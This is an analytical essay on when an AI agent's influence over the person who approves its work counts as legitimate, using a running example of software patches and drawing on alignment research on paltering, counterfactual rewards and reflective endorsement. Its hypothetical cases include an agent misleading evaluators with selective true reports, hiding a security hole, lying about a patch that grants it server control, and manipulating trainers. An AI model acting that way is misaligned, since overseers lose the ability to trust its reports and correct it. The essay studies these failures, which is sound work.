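In ordinary conversation, people infer more from an answer than it literally says, because they assume that it addresses their question and that the speaker would have mentioned anything more important. Philosophers of language call this implied meaning an implicature. A speaker can use it to mislead someone while saying only true things. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this "paltering" and distinguishes it from lying and from passively leaving something out.

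In one of their experiments, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start and needed a mechanic. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. One group could either admit the problems or lie that there had never been any. The other could either admit them or palter, by truthfully replying that the car drove very smoothly and had started without trouble the week before at −5 degrees Fahrenheit. Participants had a 30% chance of earning a one-dollar bonus if they admitted the problems, 80% if they lied and 60% if they paltered. Although paltering paid less than lying, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. Participants also rated paltering as more ethical, at 4.05 on a seven-point scale against 2.12 for lying.

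There have been questions about data in other work by one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records who handled the data for each study in this paper. In it, three of the other four co-authors state that Gino wasn't involved in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth doesn't know. The sale was imaginary and the researchers had fixed the chances of success, so the experiment measures how willing people are to palter, not how well paltering works. In their later studies, Rogers and colleagues found that paltering can get people a better deal, but that those who discover it judge it about as harshly as a lie. The person who paltered tends to stress that every statement was true, while the other person stresses that they were misled.

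A language model might not share the human reluctance to lie. But if training penalises falsehoods and still rewards approval, paltering (misleading people with true statements) remains one way to earn that approval. Williams and colleagues trained a booking assistant with a filter, and it came close to paltering when it talked users out of booking.

Some definitions of deception by AI systems cover these cases. Kenton and colleagues count withholding a signal as deceptive if the human then responds in a way that benefits the agent and would make sense only if something false were true. They think this is fair because an aligned AI system is supposed to cooperate with the human. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) includes deliberate concealment as well as fabrication, but only when the model is promoting a belief it considers false. To apply either definition, a checker has to know more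 than whether each sentence is true.

Requiring sound arguments doesn't solve the problem either. A sound argument has a true conclusion, but the agent can choose which true conclusion to argue for. It might prove that a patch fixes the reported crash and never mention that the same patch lets strangers read users' passwords. It can also offer sound reasons to approve the work that have nothing to do with its quality. Kenton and colleagues' examples of possible manipulation include guilt-tripping people and suggesting that their friends would disapprove. Similarly, an agent might point out, correctly, that rejecting its patch will delay a release and annoy the evaluator's colleagues.

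### When a false statement informs better

The truthfulness rule can also be too strict. Suppose the agent says that a patch changes only how a program reads dates, when the patch also renames a few variables without affecting what the program does. The statement is false, but an evaluator with ten minutes would understand the patch better from it than from a complete list of changes, where they might overlook the risky change to the dates.

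Sobel also gives examples in which sellers exaggerate a product's quality or referees overstate a candidate's abilities, and everyone allows for it. These statements are lies under Sobel's definition, but they needn't deceive anyone. A referee who described a good candidate as "good" might even mislead readers who are used to seeing "outstanding".

One proposal from Evans and colleagues is to give vague statements such as "It will happen around 2pm" an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and to penalise only those that score below a threshold. Under that rule, a harmless simplification might be acceptable. Kenton and colleagues are stricter and count even white lies as deceptive, because they want people to know whether what an AI system says is true. They also expect that such a system can usually help people without saying anything false.

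The stricter view seems better for an agent trained on approval. Such an agent gains most from simplifications that make its work look good, and an evaluator who doesn't know the details can't easily tell these from helpful ones. The agent could also easily meet the stricter standard here by saying that the patch changes "almost nothing except" the way the program reads dates. A small change of wording wouldn't solve the problem with the lenient test, because everything the agent reports about it is already exact.

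## Can influence be judged by comparing verdicts with and without it?

Since a rule about the agent's statements isn't enough, another approach is to compare the evaluator's judgment with a reference point. This might be the facts, the verdict the evaluator would have given without the agent, or the verdict they would give if they knew everything relevant. The informed verdict gives the best definition when only the evaluator's beliefs are at stake. But it is hard to apply, because someone has to work out what that verdict would be, and often the agent is best placed to do so.

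### Do the evaluator's beliefs become more accurate?

Under an accuracy test, influence is legitimate if it brings the evaluator's beliefs closer to the truth. A common way to measure this is the Brier score, the squared error of a probability:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here *p* is the evaluator's probability that a patch is sound, and *x* is 1 if the patch is sound and 0 if it is faulty. A lower score is better, and the score for many patches is the average of their individual scores.

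In the running example, 30% of patches are sound and the evaluator needs at least 50% confidence to approve one. If the agent says nothing, the evaluator gives every patch a probability of 0.3, and the average score is

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

Suppose the agent instead truthfully reports the results of the lenient test from the previous section. The test passes 60% of patches, and the evaluator gives each of these a 0.5 probability of being sound, which scores 0.25 whether the patch is sound or not. The evaluator knows that the 40% that fail are faulty, so those score 0. The average score is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

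| What the agent does | Brier score | Patches approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.21 | 0% | 70% |
| Reports the lenient test | 0.15 | 60% | 70% |
| Discloses everything | 0 | 30% | 100% |

The selective report passes the accuracy test even though it doesn't improve the evaluator's decisions, because it gets as many faulty patches approved as sound ones.

The two measures differ because the Brier score reflects how useful a belief is for decisions in general, while this evaluator makes one kind of decision with one threshold. Someone who needed only 40% confidence would gain from the same report, since a patch with a 50% chance of being sound would be well worth approving. But an agent facing that person would have picked an even more lenient test, so that a patch that passed had exactly a 40% chance of being sound.

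If an evaluator knows the agent's strategy and reasons correctly, the agent's reports cannot make their expected Brier score worse. For a well-founded belief *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*), and spreading beliefs out around the same average can only lower the average score or leave it unchanged. The accuracy test would therefore pass every strategy the agent could use on such an evaluator. It is better at detecting strategies that exploit credulity. An evaluator who wrongly assumed that only sound patches pass would be certain that every passing patch was sound, when half of them would be faulty. Their score would be 0.30, worse than under silence.

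The designer must also choose which beliefs to score. Suppose a patch fixes a crash but opens a security hole. Before hearing from the agent, the evaluator thinks it 50% likely that the patch fixes the crash and 5% likely that it opens a hole. The agent explains the fix clearly, and the two figures become 95% and 2%. The squared error about the crash falls from 0.25 to 0.0025, while the error about the hole rises from 0.9025 to 0.9604. The total error falls, so the evaluator is more accurate overall even though it is further from the truth on the question that should decide the verdict. The designer could give the security question more weight, but would have to know in advance that it was the important one.

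Asking people what they believe is a much better way to measure influence than using software to look for manipulation in the text of a conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) compared prompts from existing automated detectors with changes in people's beliefs and found no correlation. Recording only whether a person accepted an answer can also miss influence. If an evaluator's confidence that a faulty patch is correct rises from 30% to 45%, they still reject it, so a record of verdicts would show no change. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recommends measuring both the direction and the size of belief change, since the amount of detail in an answer and the confidence of its wording can affect both.

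The accuracy test requires knowing the right answers as well as measuring beliefs. Wen and colleagues had right answers for all their questions and programs. Developers usually train on approval because they lack such answers, and if they had them for every case, they could reward correctness directly. The test is therefore more useful for checking a sample of an agent's work than for supplying its everyday reward.

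### The verdict without the agent

Comparing a person's verdict with the one they would have reached without the AI's influence doesn't require knowing which verdict is right. Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* discusses one version of this approach, a stopgap proposed by the AI safety researcher Max Harms. Harms doesn't know how to formally define the difference between good counsel and manipulation, so suggests penalising the AI for both. The AI would lose reward whenever a person's values differed from what they would have been had it done nothing. Harms admits that this would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy.

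A related idea removes the reward for influence without penalising influence itself. Everitt and colleagues call it a counterfactual reward function. The agent maximises

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ)

where Sₜ is the actual state of the world at time *t*, and Θ̃ₜ stands for the settings that the reward function *would* have had at that time if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent acts in the real world, but the standard for judging its actions comes from a world in which it behaved harmlessly.

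Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, show how to build such a standard from any process by which an agent learns its reward function:

P(R | μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

Here μ is the environment, including facts about the people in it, π is the fixed policy, and *h* is a complete history of actions and observations. For each history the fixed policy might produce, the formula takes the probability that the learning process would settle on reward function *R* and weights it by how likely the history is. The agent's real actions don't appear in the formula, so they can't change the result.

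Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a note in an envelope. If the agent has to maximise whatever reward someone writes on the note an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If it has to maximise what someone *would* have written had nobody switched it on, it can still write a note, but that note provides no information about its goal.

Everitt and colleagues claim that the only reason such an agent may have to influence its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This holds if the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world, carries no information about how the world will change, and rewards only states of the world and not its own future settings. In their grid world of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that under that policy the user would have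 set the reward to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds and gains nothing by stepping on the tiles that change the settings. The remaining incentive to gather information can still be harmful. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to find out what they prefer.

In an experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent could collect money, worth 10 points to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor. It could find out which career was right by asking its mother or father, and it lost 0.1 points for each step. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking, stayed undecided and took the money. It scored 4.9 points by its own estimate but −0.1 by the standard for a doctor. The counterfactual agent went by what the mother would have said under a fixed policy of asking her, so it took the stethoscope and scored 0.9.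 In another version, the parents' answers were independent, and the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. It averaged 2.45 points by the mother's standard, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

These results show that the method removes an agent's incentive to choose or avoid its teacher. But the mother's answer counts as correct only because the researchers chose asking her as the fixed policy and scored both agents by that policy's result.

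### Which policy counts as harmless?

The choice of fixed policy matters just as much for the patches. If the fixed policy is silence, the evaluator rejects everything, so an agent rewarded by those verdicts gets nothing for sound patches, however well it explains them. If the fixed policy is to disclose every fault, the evaluator approves exactly the sound patches, which is the right result. But whoever chose that policy had already decided that full disclosure is harmless and selective reporting isn't, which the comparison was supposed to establish.

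Experiments on persuasion involve a similar choice. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* compared conversations with a model to reading static flip cards. On health topics, the explicitly steered version of the model flipped people's beliefs more often than the cards did. The version without explicit steering was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's beliefs. The cards may themselves strengthen beliefs, so comparing this version to no information at all could have given a different result.

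The comparison also has to cover each verdict separately, not just the average. Armstrong and colleagues show why with a game of chess. A coin toss decides which colour the agent will play, and normally the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward so that it gains if the other side wins. Either way, white and black each have a 50% chance of being the side whose win is rewarded, so the swap doesn't change the average. But after the swap the agent has to lose the game, which is much easier than winning it.

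A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change its average result, and *uninfluenceable* if its result depends only on facts about the environment. There is a similar gap with the lenient test, which can't change a rational evaluator's average belief but still raises approval from 0% to 60%.

Another difficulty is that the baseline includes everything else that would have happened to the evaluator. If a colleague would have misled them about a patch, an agent that corrects the mistake moves the verdict away from the baseline. A baseline in which the agent pauses for only a minute would avoid some of this, because any help it had already given would remain. But it would also hide influence that builds up slowly, because each new baseline would include the agent's earlier effects on the evaluator's judgment.

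Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. So even with a well-chosen baseline, the agent may keep following uninformed instructions after an honest explanation leads the user to change them. More broadly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of AI systems' influence is benign or even beneficial, and that efforts to minimise manipulation could make the systems less useful.

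### When facts change what people want

Byrnes raised a similar objection to Harms's stopgap, pointing out that even plain true information can change what a person wants. In a reply to the post, Harms agreed and listed an AI that warps people's values by telling them a series of facts among the things to worry about. But Harms distinguished terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake, from plans for achieving them. The stopgap would let the AI tell someone that a store is closed, which changes their plan to go there. It wouldn't let the AI change how much someone cares about pigs by telling intense stories about their suffering, unless the stories were needed to counteract some other pressure.

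Harms gave a second example, about driving home from work. Harms learned that an accident had closed the road through a small town and took a detour. The news changed the plan but not the goal of getting home. Byrnes then added a note to the post saying that the original objection may have been overstated, but Byrnes still had no good idea how to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI the post is about.

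The reply answers the objection about ordinary facts, but it also shows that the stopgap covers little, because a lie about the store, like the truth, changes only the person's plan. The patch-writing agent could lie about every patch it submits without changing the evaluator's desire for working software. A baseline that protects only values therefore needs a separate test for beliefs.

It isn't always clear whether someone's beliefs have changed or what they care about has. Someone who already cares about animal suffering may hear a story about how farmers keep pigs, learn something new, and change their diet. Someone else may learn nothing new from the same story but find it so moving that they start to care. Many listeners will do some of both. Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods of learning from human feedback don't separate beliefs from preferences, and pick up people's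 biases and moods as well. One option they mention for handling beliefs is to score everything the AI does by how the person would judge it if their beliefs were correct.

### What a fully informed evaluator would say

Influence passes the informed-judgment test if it moves the evaluator's verdict towards the one they would give if fully informed. In the patch example, a fully informed evaluator would approve the sound 30% and reject the rest. Compared with silence, the lenient test moves the verdict towards informed judgment for 30% of patches, moves it away for another 30%, and leaves it unchanged for the remaining 40%.

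If we judge each report separately, half of the approvals the agent wins are legitimate. This seems wrong, because the agent sends the same message, "it passed", every time, and the evaluator can't tell the two halves apart. Judging reports separately is also unfair to an honest agent that runs the best test available and occasionally misses a fault. It also excuses some lies, since an agent that invents a test result for a sound patch has moved the verdict in the right direction.

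Judging the agent's whole policy gives a more sensible answer here. The policy moves 30% of verdicts towards the truth and 30% away from it, so there is no net improvement. But a policy can improve on silence and still hide something. Suppose the agent chose a stricter test, which only one in seven of the faulty patches passed. The evaluator would then approve all the sound patches, along with faulty ones that make up 10% of the total, and 90% of their verdicts would be correct, compared with 70% if the agent said nothing. Yet the agent knows which patches are faulty and could have brought the figure to 100%. The better comparison is therefore with the most informative report the agent could have given.

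A simple average also lets an agent offset bad reports with good ones. An agent could honestly describe 99 small patches and then lie about one that gives it control of the company's servers. Its policy would move 99% of verdicts in the right direction, but no informed evaluator would accept it. So anyone judging the whole policy has to weight each mistake by how much harm it does.

### Can anyone define the informed verdict?

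Informed judgment has a fairly clear meaning for a patch, because there is a fact about whether the program works. The meaning is less clear for questions of value, where the verdict people reach may depend on the order in which they learn things.

A commenter on Byrnes's post gives an example about how much a person values cats compared with dogs. An AI can offer the person many experiences, some favouring cats and some dogs, and each has less effect than the one before. Suppose the first shifts the person's view by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on, and that two of them favour cats and two favour dogs. If the cat experiences come first, the total shift is

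1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/16 = 9/16

towards cats. If the dog experiences come first, it is 9/16 towards dogs. The person has had the same four experiences either way, so "what they would think if they had seen everything" has no single answer.

The commenter suggests dealing with this by averaging over the futures the AI could bring about. If the experiences are balanced, the person's view stays where it is. But if one powerful experience shifts people towards cats by a full point, and nothing comparable exists for dogs, the answer depends on how likely we think the person should be to have that experience. Giving equal weight to having it and not having it produces a shift of half a point, and someone has to justify that weighting.

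On a purely factual question, a careful reasoner should reach the same belief whatever order the evidence comes in, but a tired rater reading a long report might not.

Human understanding also has limits. An evaluator who grasped every consequence of a change to a million-line program would be very unlike the real one. Carroll and colleagues trace the idea of a fully informed evaluator to philosophical accounts of an "ideal observer". Roderick Firth, who developed one such account in 1952, thought this observer would have to be omniscient. Carroll and colleagues conclude that nobody can put a person into that state and ask for a verdict. One could instead try to infer the ideal verdict from the flawed ones people actually give, but this requires an accurate model of their errors, and the paper cites earlier work showing that such a model can't be learned in general.

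Byrnes discusses judging influence by what an idealised copy of the person would conclude, given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. Counsel would push the person towards the copy's conclusions, and manipulation would push them away. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but doubts that the result is well defined. The copy might go mad with so much time, and it is unclear how many people would arrive at true beliefs even under ideal conditions.

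A weaker standard avoids some of these problems. We could ask what a competent programmer would say after a week with the patch, and people can sometimes find out by spending the week. This standard doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right, but it would expose most of what a lenient test misses.

### Who works it out?

Stuart Armstrong, in *The limits of corrigibility*, describes an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He doesn't have time to look through them all, so the valet can sway him by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top. A representative selection would be fairer, and asking the billionaire what he wants to base his decision on might be better still. But if he says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows he also values flattery, it isn't obvious which pictures a fair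 valet would choose.

Armstrong argues that a list of forbidden methods can't settle such cases if an AI can convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation. The remaining option is to compare the outcome with an idealised version, which the AI would have to work out. An AI that can do so has already done most of the work of finding out what people value, and Armstrong asks why it shouldn't then pursue those values directly. The AI might need only a range of acceptable outcomes instead of a single answer, but Armstrong thinks it would still have to do almost all of that work.

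This is a particular problem when approval is the reward, because the agent gains by answering "approve" when asked what an informed evaluator would decide. The evaluator therefore needs to get that estimate from another source.

For patches, influence can be judged by comparing verdicts. If independent programmers thoroughly examined 100 randomly chosen patches that the evaluator had approved after the lenient test, they would expect to find about 50 faulty ones. That would reveal the agent's policy without the agent's help, although it wouldn't identify which of the unexamined patches were faulty. The method fails if the agent can hide faults that nobody else can find.

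### Eight answers to whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues examine the wider problem of choosing a reference point when an AI system can change the person who judges it. They say that a system influences someone if the person's judgments develop differently from how they would have under a policy of doing nothing. They then compare eight objectives that such a system might have:

| Objective | Judgment that counts | Main weakness |
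|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores their earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early judgments |
| Natural shifts reward | The one they would have had at each moment without the system | Gives up on improving people's judgment, and can still cause harmful influence |
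| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step, ignoring the future | Still allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One judgment chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every judgment the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

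They find that each objective either permits undesirable influence or is impractically cautious. The natural shifts objective is close to the counterfactual reward function, and one of their examples shows how it can go wrong. Derek wants above all to be a poet but never acts on it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would hate it. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition, so under this objective the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there. This doesn't contradict the claim by Everitt and colleagues, because the change in Derek's feelings is a side effect of giving him what he wanted, and the assistant gains nothing from it.

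Informed judgment is one form of privileged reward, and Carroll and colleagues don't object to privileged reward if the chosen judgment is good. They worry that choosing it requires a decision about values that can't be derived from the formal model. Privileged reward can also fail, as in Derek's case, if satisfying the chosen judgment changes the person so that they no longer share it.

ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every judgment the person could come to hold. From the allowed policies, it selects one for which no other is at least as good under every judgment and better under at least one. In the case of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, only inaction is allowed, because the original Bob objects to any exposure.

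The patches are an easier case. If reading takes no time or effort, an evaluator expects to decide at least as well with a full account of a patch as without one, whether they start out hopeful or doubtful. The lenient test leaves the evaluator no better off than if they had been told nothing, so full disclosure is better.

Carroll and colleagues use tiny, invented examples, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail in practice. They also assume that the designer knows exactly how people's judgments change, which makes the problem easier than it is. Even so, they are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose judgment should count.

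These comparisons are hardest when values change. If one evaluator knows about a software fault and another doesn't, both still want working software, so the uninformed evaluator would normally accept the informed one's verdict. That gives us a reason to prefer the informed verdict. The two versions of Bob may not share a goal in this way. If he likes conspiracy videos only because he now believes false theories, informed judgment counts against showing them to him. Informed judgment can also support the statistics course that he dreaded and then came to value, even though the ratings in the two stories are identical. But if Bob knows the theories are false and has come to enjoy the videos anyway, giving him more information won't help us decide which version of him to listen to.

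## Does the evaluator's later endorsement make the influence legitimate?

When an agent changes what someone wants, more information may not settle whose judgment should count. One proposal is to let the evaluator decide, so that the influence is legitimate if they accept, after careful thought, how the agent changed their mind. Their endorsement is useful evidence, but it isn't enough, because an agent that manipulates someone may also lead them to endorse the manipulation.

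The view does have an advantage over the accuracy test. An evaluator who knows how the agent chose the lenient test has no reason, on reflection, to give up their 50% confidence in a patch that passes. But they have good reason to object to how the agent informed them, because it could have told them which patches were faulty. They would have no such objection after a full and honest explanation.

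### What a better-informed self would advise

Philosophers have long used idealised reflection to define what is good for a person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water. Ideal-advisor theories ask what a fully informed version of this person would advise them to do. They ask about advice because what the informed version wants can differ from what is good for the actual person. For example, someone who wants to see a film may need to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them has no wish to, because they already know.

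Philosophers have developed the idea in different ways. Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton defined a person's good as what they would want themselves to want if they saw their actual situation with full information and reasoned without error. Michael Smith argued similarly that our reasons for action depend on what a fully rational version of us would want us to do in our actual circumstances.

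Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a related goal for a very powerful AI system. The system should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish they were, as far as their wishes would then agree. In a simple case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so handing him box A doesn't help him.

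Yudkowsky also considers how far such reasoning may move from the actual person. The distance is short if Fred would readily agree once someone explained the conclusion, and long if he would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks that people helping each other should stay at short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his judgment. A short distance is usually enough for patches, since an evaluator who wants working software will quickly agree to reject a patch once they see the fault.

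### Trusting a later self

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, gives a formal account of endorsement in *Legitimate Deliberation*. Alice endorses Bob's opinion if she expects that she would adopt it on learning what it was. For a claim X, we can write this as

P_Alice(X | P_Bob(X) = p) = p

If Alice learned that Bob gave X an 80% probability, she would expect to give it 80% too. She might endorse Bob's opinions about everything or only about one subject.

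If we replace Bob with Alice's own future self, the formula becomes the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Under this principle, people should trust the opinions they expect to hold later. *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen, 1995) includes the example of a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain in the evening. The forecast is clearly defective because, under the forecaster's own procedures, any data that could arrive overnight will bring the figure below 20% by morning.

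But a later self isn't always better informed. Demski wouldn't trust next year's Demski to remember yesterday's lunch, and notes that being drunk, exhausted or dreaming makes a person's thinking less trustworthy. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) discusses a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing that they're about to take it shouldn't make someone more confident that they can fly.

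Another of Briggs's examples is closer to persuasion. You are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. Persi is so eloquent that you will believe whatever he reports, even if he is guessing. If you learn now that you will later be certain of heads, your current probability of heads should be

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Briggs's general rule is to take the later probability and subtract the amount by which you expect it to be too high. Here that is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

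The same correction works for patches. Suppose the evaluator knows in advance that they will treat a pass on the lenient test as proof that a patch is sound. Only half of the passing patches are sound, so if they foresee being certain about a patch, they should now give it a 50% chance, a correction of 0.5. If the agent could convince them that any patch was sound, their later certainty would not be evidence about the patch, and they should give it a 30% chance, the share of all patches that are sound.

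Van Fraassen defends the reflection principle by denying that such cases are real exceptions. Words a hypnotist plants in someone's mind aren't that person's own opinions, and someone who knows that an influence is coming can take care not to mistake an inclination for a considered view. This is good advice for an evaluator who knows what the agent is doing, but it helps less if the agent's persuasion feels to them like learning.

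Spohn (2023) adds the principle that someone looking back who has forgotten things or become confused should trust their earlier self, as long as they know what that self believed. Which self to trust depends on which is better placed to judge, and Spohn leaves that decision to the person in the first instance. Spohn also notes that people who claim to have had an epiphany feel they now see more clearly. A manipulated evaluator may feel the same way, and would then confidently apply the wrong principle.

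### Why an agent shouldn't maximise endorsement

Demski considers an AI system that learns to predict what people endorse and then searches for whatever they would endorse most. Such a system would probably exploit an error in how people decide what to trust.

A rough calculation shows how much searching can matter. Suppose an evaluator who reflects carefully sees through 99% of misleading explanations. An agent that picks one at random has a 1% chance of fooling them. If it can first try 200 explanations on an accurate model of the evaluator, and each has an independent 1% chance, then the chance that at least one will work is

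1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The evaluator reflects as well as before, but sees only the explanation that the agent selected because they would endorse it even after they reflect.

Demski therefore distinguishes endorsed reasoning, which people do trust, from legitimate reasoning, which they should trust. Since people know they have endorsed mistakes before, they can treat endorsement as an imperfect sign of legitimacy. An AI system could then "quantilize" endorsement, which roughly means choosing at random among options that people would endorse strongly instead of searching for the one they would endorse most.

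Demski lists dozens of features that may count towards legitimacy but doesn't define it. For example, influence may be more legitimate if the reasoning is valid, if nobody steered it towards a chosen conclusion, or if no equally good argument supports the opposite. Demski suspects that legitimacy is as complex as human values and that people and AI systems will have to learn about it together. That may be right, but it leaves "legitimate" as a label for a standard we still have to find. One commenter also points out that people's ideas of legitimacy conflict.

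Demski imagines an AI system that completely trusts its own future beliefs, including those it will get from further training. If it expects its trainers to conclude tomorrow that it should have shut down today, it shuts down today. This is useful while the trainers remain in control. But the system would also trust feedback it had obtained by manipulating them, so it might manipulate them into approving of the manipulation. Demski would instead have it trust only the future beliefs it expects to reach legitimately, so it would give no weight to approval it could win only by manipulation. This requires the system to recognise manipulation, and Demski warns that missing even some methods could be catastrophic.

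### Where should reflection start?

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which an AI assistant changes the user whose later endorsement would justify its influence. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant maximises her future satisfaction, and it can do that better by soothing her worries than by constantly encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt, is truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did. When she made her original request, she might have been horrified by this outcome.

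Asking the later Alice to think harder may not help, because she no longer has the worries that would make her object. Using her endorsement to test whether her new judgment is trustworthy is circular, because the endorsement comes from that same judgment. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but the actual Yudkowsky doesn't want that to count as a reason to give it to him.

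Reflection can be biased even without an agent's influence. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. An evaluator who hesitantly approved a patch may therefore later endorse the approval partly because they gave it. People also favour a medical treatment more when they are told its survival rate than when they are told the equivalent death rate, so whoever words the question can influence the answer.

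Reflection therefore has to start from a state that the agent hasn't shaped, such as the evaluator's judgment before the influence. In Homer's story, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows the sirens' song will change his mind. An evaluator could likewise decide in advance which ways of changing their mind to accept. A commenter on *The limits of corrigibility* suggests something similar for the billionaire choosing between causes. Ideally, the AI would tell him all the ways it thinks it could convince him, then ask which he would endorse.

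People can agree to methods in advance without knowing what they will learn. An evaluator might agree to hear about failed tests but refuse flattery. Letting an evaluator's earlier self decide which conclusions are acceptable is riskier. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that judged everything by his initial views would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The earlier judgment is also no longer independent of the agent if the two had been working together for months.

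Another option is to tell the evaluator exactly how the agent influenced them and then ask again. Someone who took every pass on the lenient test as proof would drop from certainty to 50% after learning how the agent chose the test. If an evaluator still accepts an explanation after learning what the agent knew and left out, their endorsement is much stronger evidence. But disclosure corrects false beliefs better than it reverses changes in what people want. Alice could learn everything her assistant did and still not mind. The agent may also be the only one who knows what it left out.

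Even after disclosure, it can be hard to say what the evaluator should believe. Suppose the agent misleads them on Monday and they learn relevant facts on Tuesday. Their judgment from before Monday doesn't reflect the new facts, and their judgment on Tuesday still rests partly on the deception. In such mixed cases, Spohn suggests trusting the judgment they would have reached with the new facts but without the deception, though he has no general method for working out what that would be.

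A third party who has never dealt with the agent could judge the influence instead. This works well for patches, because a reviewer and the evaluator both want working software. The reviewer should examine the patch before reading the agent's explanation, which might sway them too. In Alice's case, a doctor and a friend who loves food might disagree, and neither can endorse the change on her behalf. Using an outside judge avoids the circularity, but it means giving up the idea that Alice should decide.

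For questions of fact, disclosing the influence and having an outsider check the account is probably best. For changes in what people want, getting their agreement to the method beforehand seems fairer, because it leaves the decision with them and doesn't fix the conclusion in advance.

### Could an ideal advisor decide?

Choosing a starting point would be easier if every version of a person would reach the same view after enough idealisation. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel (not the economist Joel Sobel, cited earlier) gave several reasons to doubt that they would. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* summarises them. A person's outlook changes over time, so they have many possible ideal advisors, who may disagree. Some lives may also be impossible to judge without living them, and living one may prevent a fair judgment of another.

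An advisor could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the advisor insane. Sobel also worries that an advisor used to near-perfection might decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

In an article that Norlin (1995) reviewed, Connie Rosati further argues that a person's good must connect with what they care about, and they may not care about what their ideal advisor wants for them. For instance, the advisor needs empathy to understand how a tactless person hurts their friends, but if the tactless person has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may not matter to them. Rosati also doubts that the idea of an ideal advisor is coherent. Someone who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an insensitive one might have no stable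 personality from which to prefer either.

Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't show such an advisor to be impossible, and that the objections apply only to theories requiring complete information. A theory based on what the person is capable of knowing might avoid them. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* considers a different reply, in which an AI system simulates versions of the person who have developed in different ways and lets them vote and make trades. No version has to forget any lives, and together they reach one decision. But that decision depends on which versions get a vote. If most of the possible lives would drive the person insane, most of a randomly chosen group of voters could be insane.

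These objections matter little for patches, since finding out whether a program works doesn't require living several lives. According to Spohn, one of two states of belief is always better because beliefs have a single standard, truth, whereas people use many standards when they consider what kind of person to become and may have no clear preference. So more reflection might not produce a single answer in Alice's case.

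### Judging how the change came about

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann judges a change by how it comes about, not by whether the new values are good or whether the person is glad to have them.

Suppose Daniel, Elsa and Finley all come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring at first but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches one recommended video after another until jazz becomes an obsession. All three might endorse their new taste, so endorsement alone can't show whose change was legitimate. Ammann thinks the main difference is how far each person directs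 the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. By this standard Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's isn't, and Finley's is somewhere in between.

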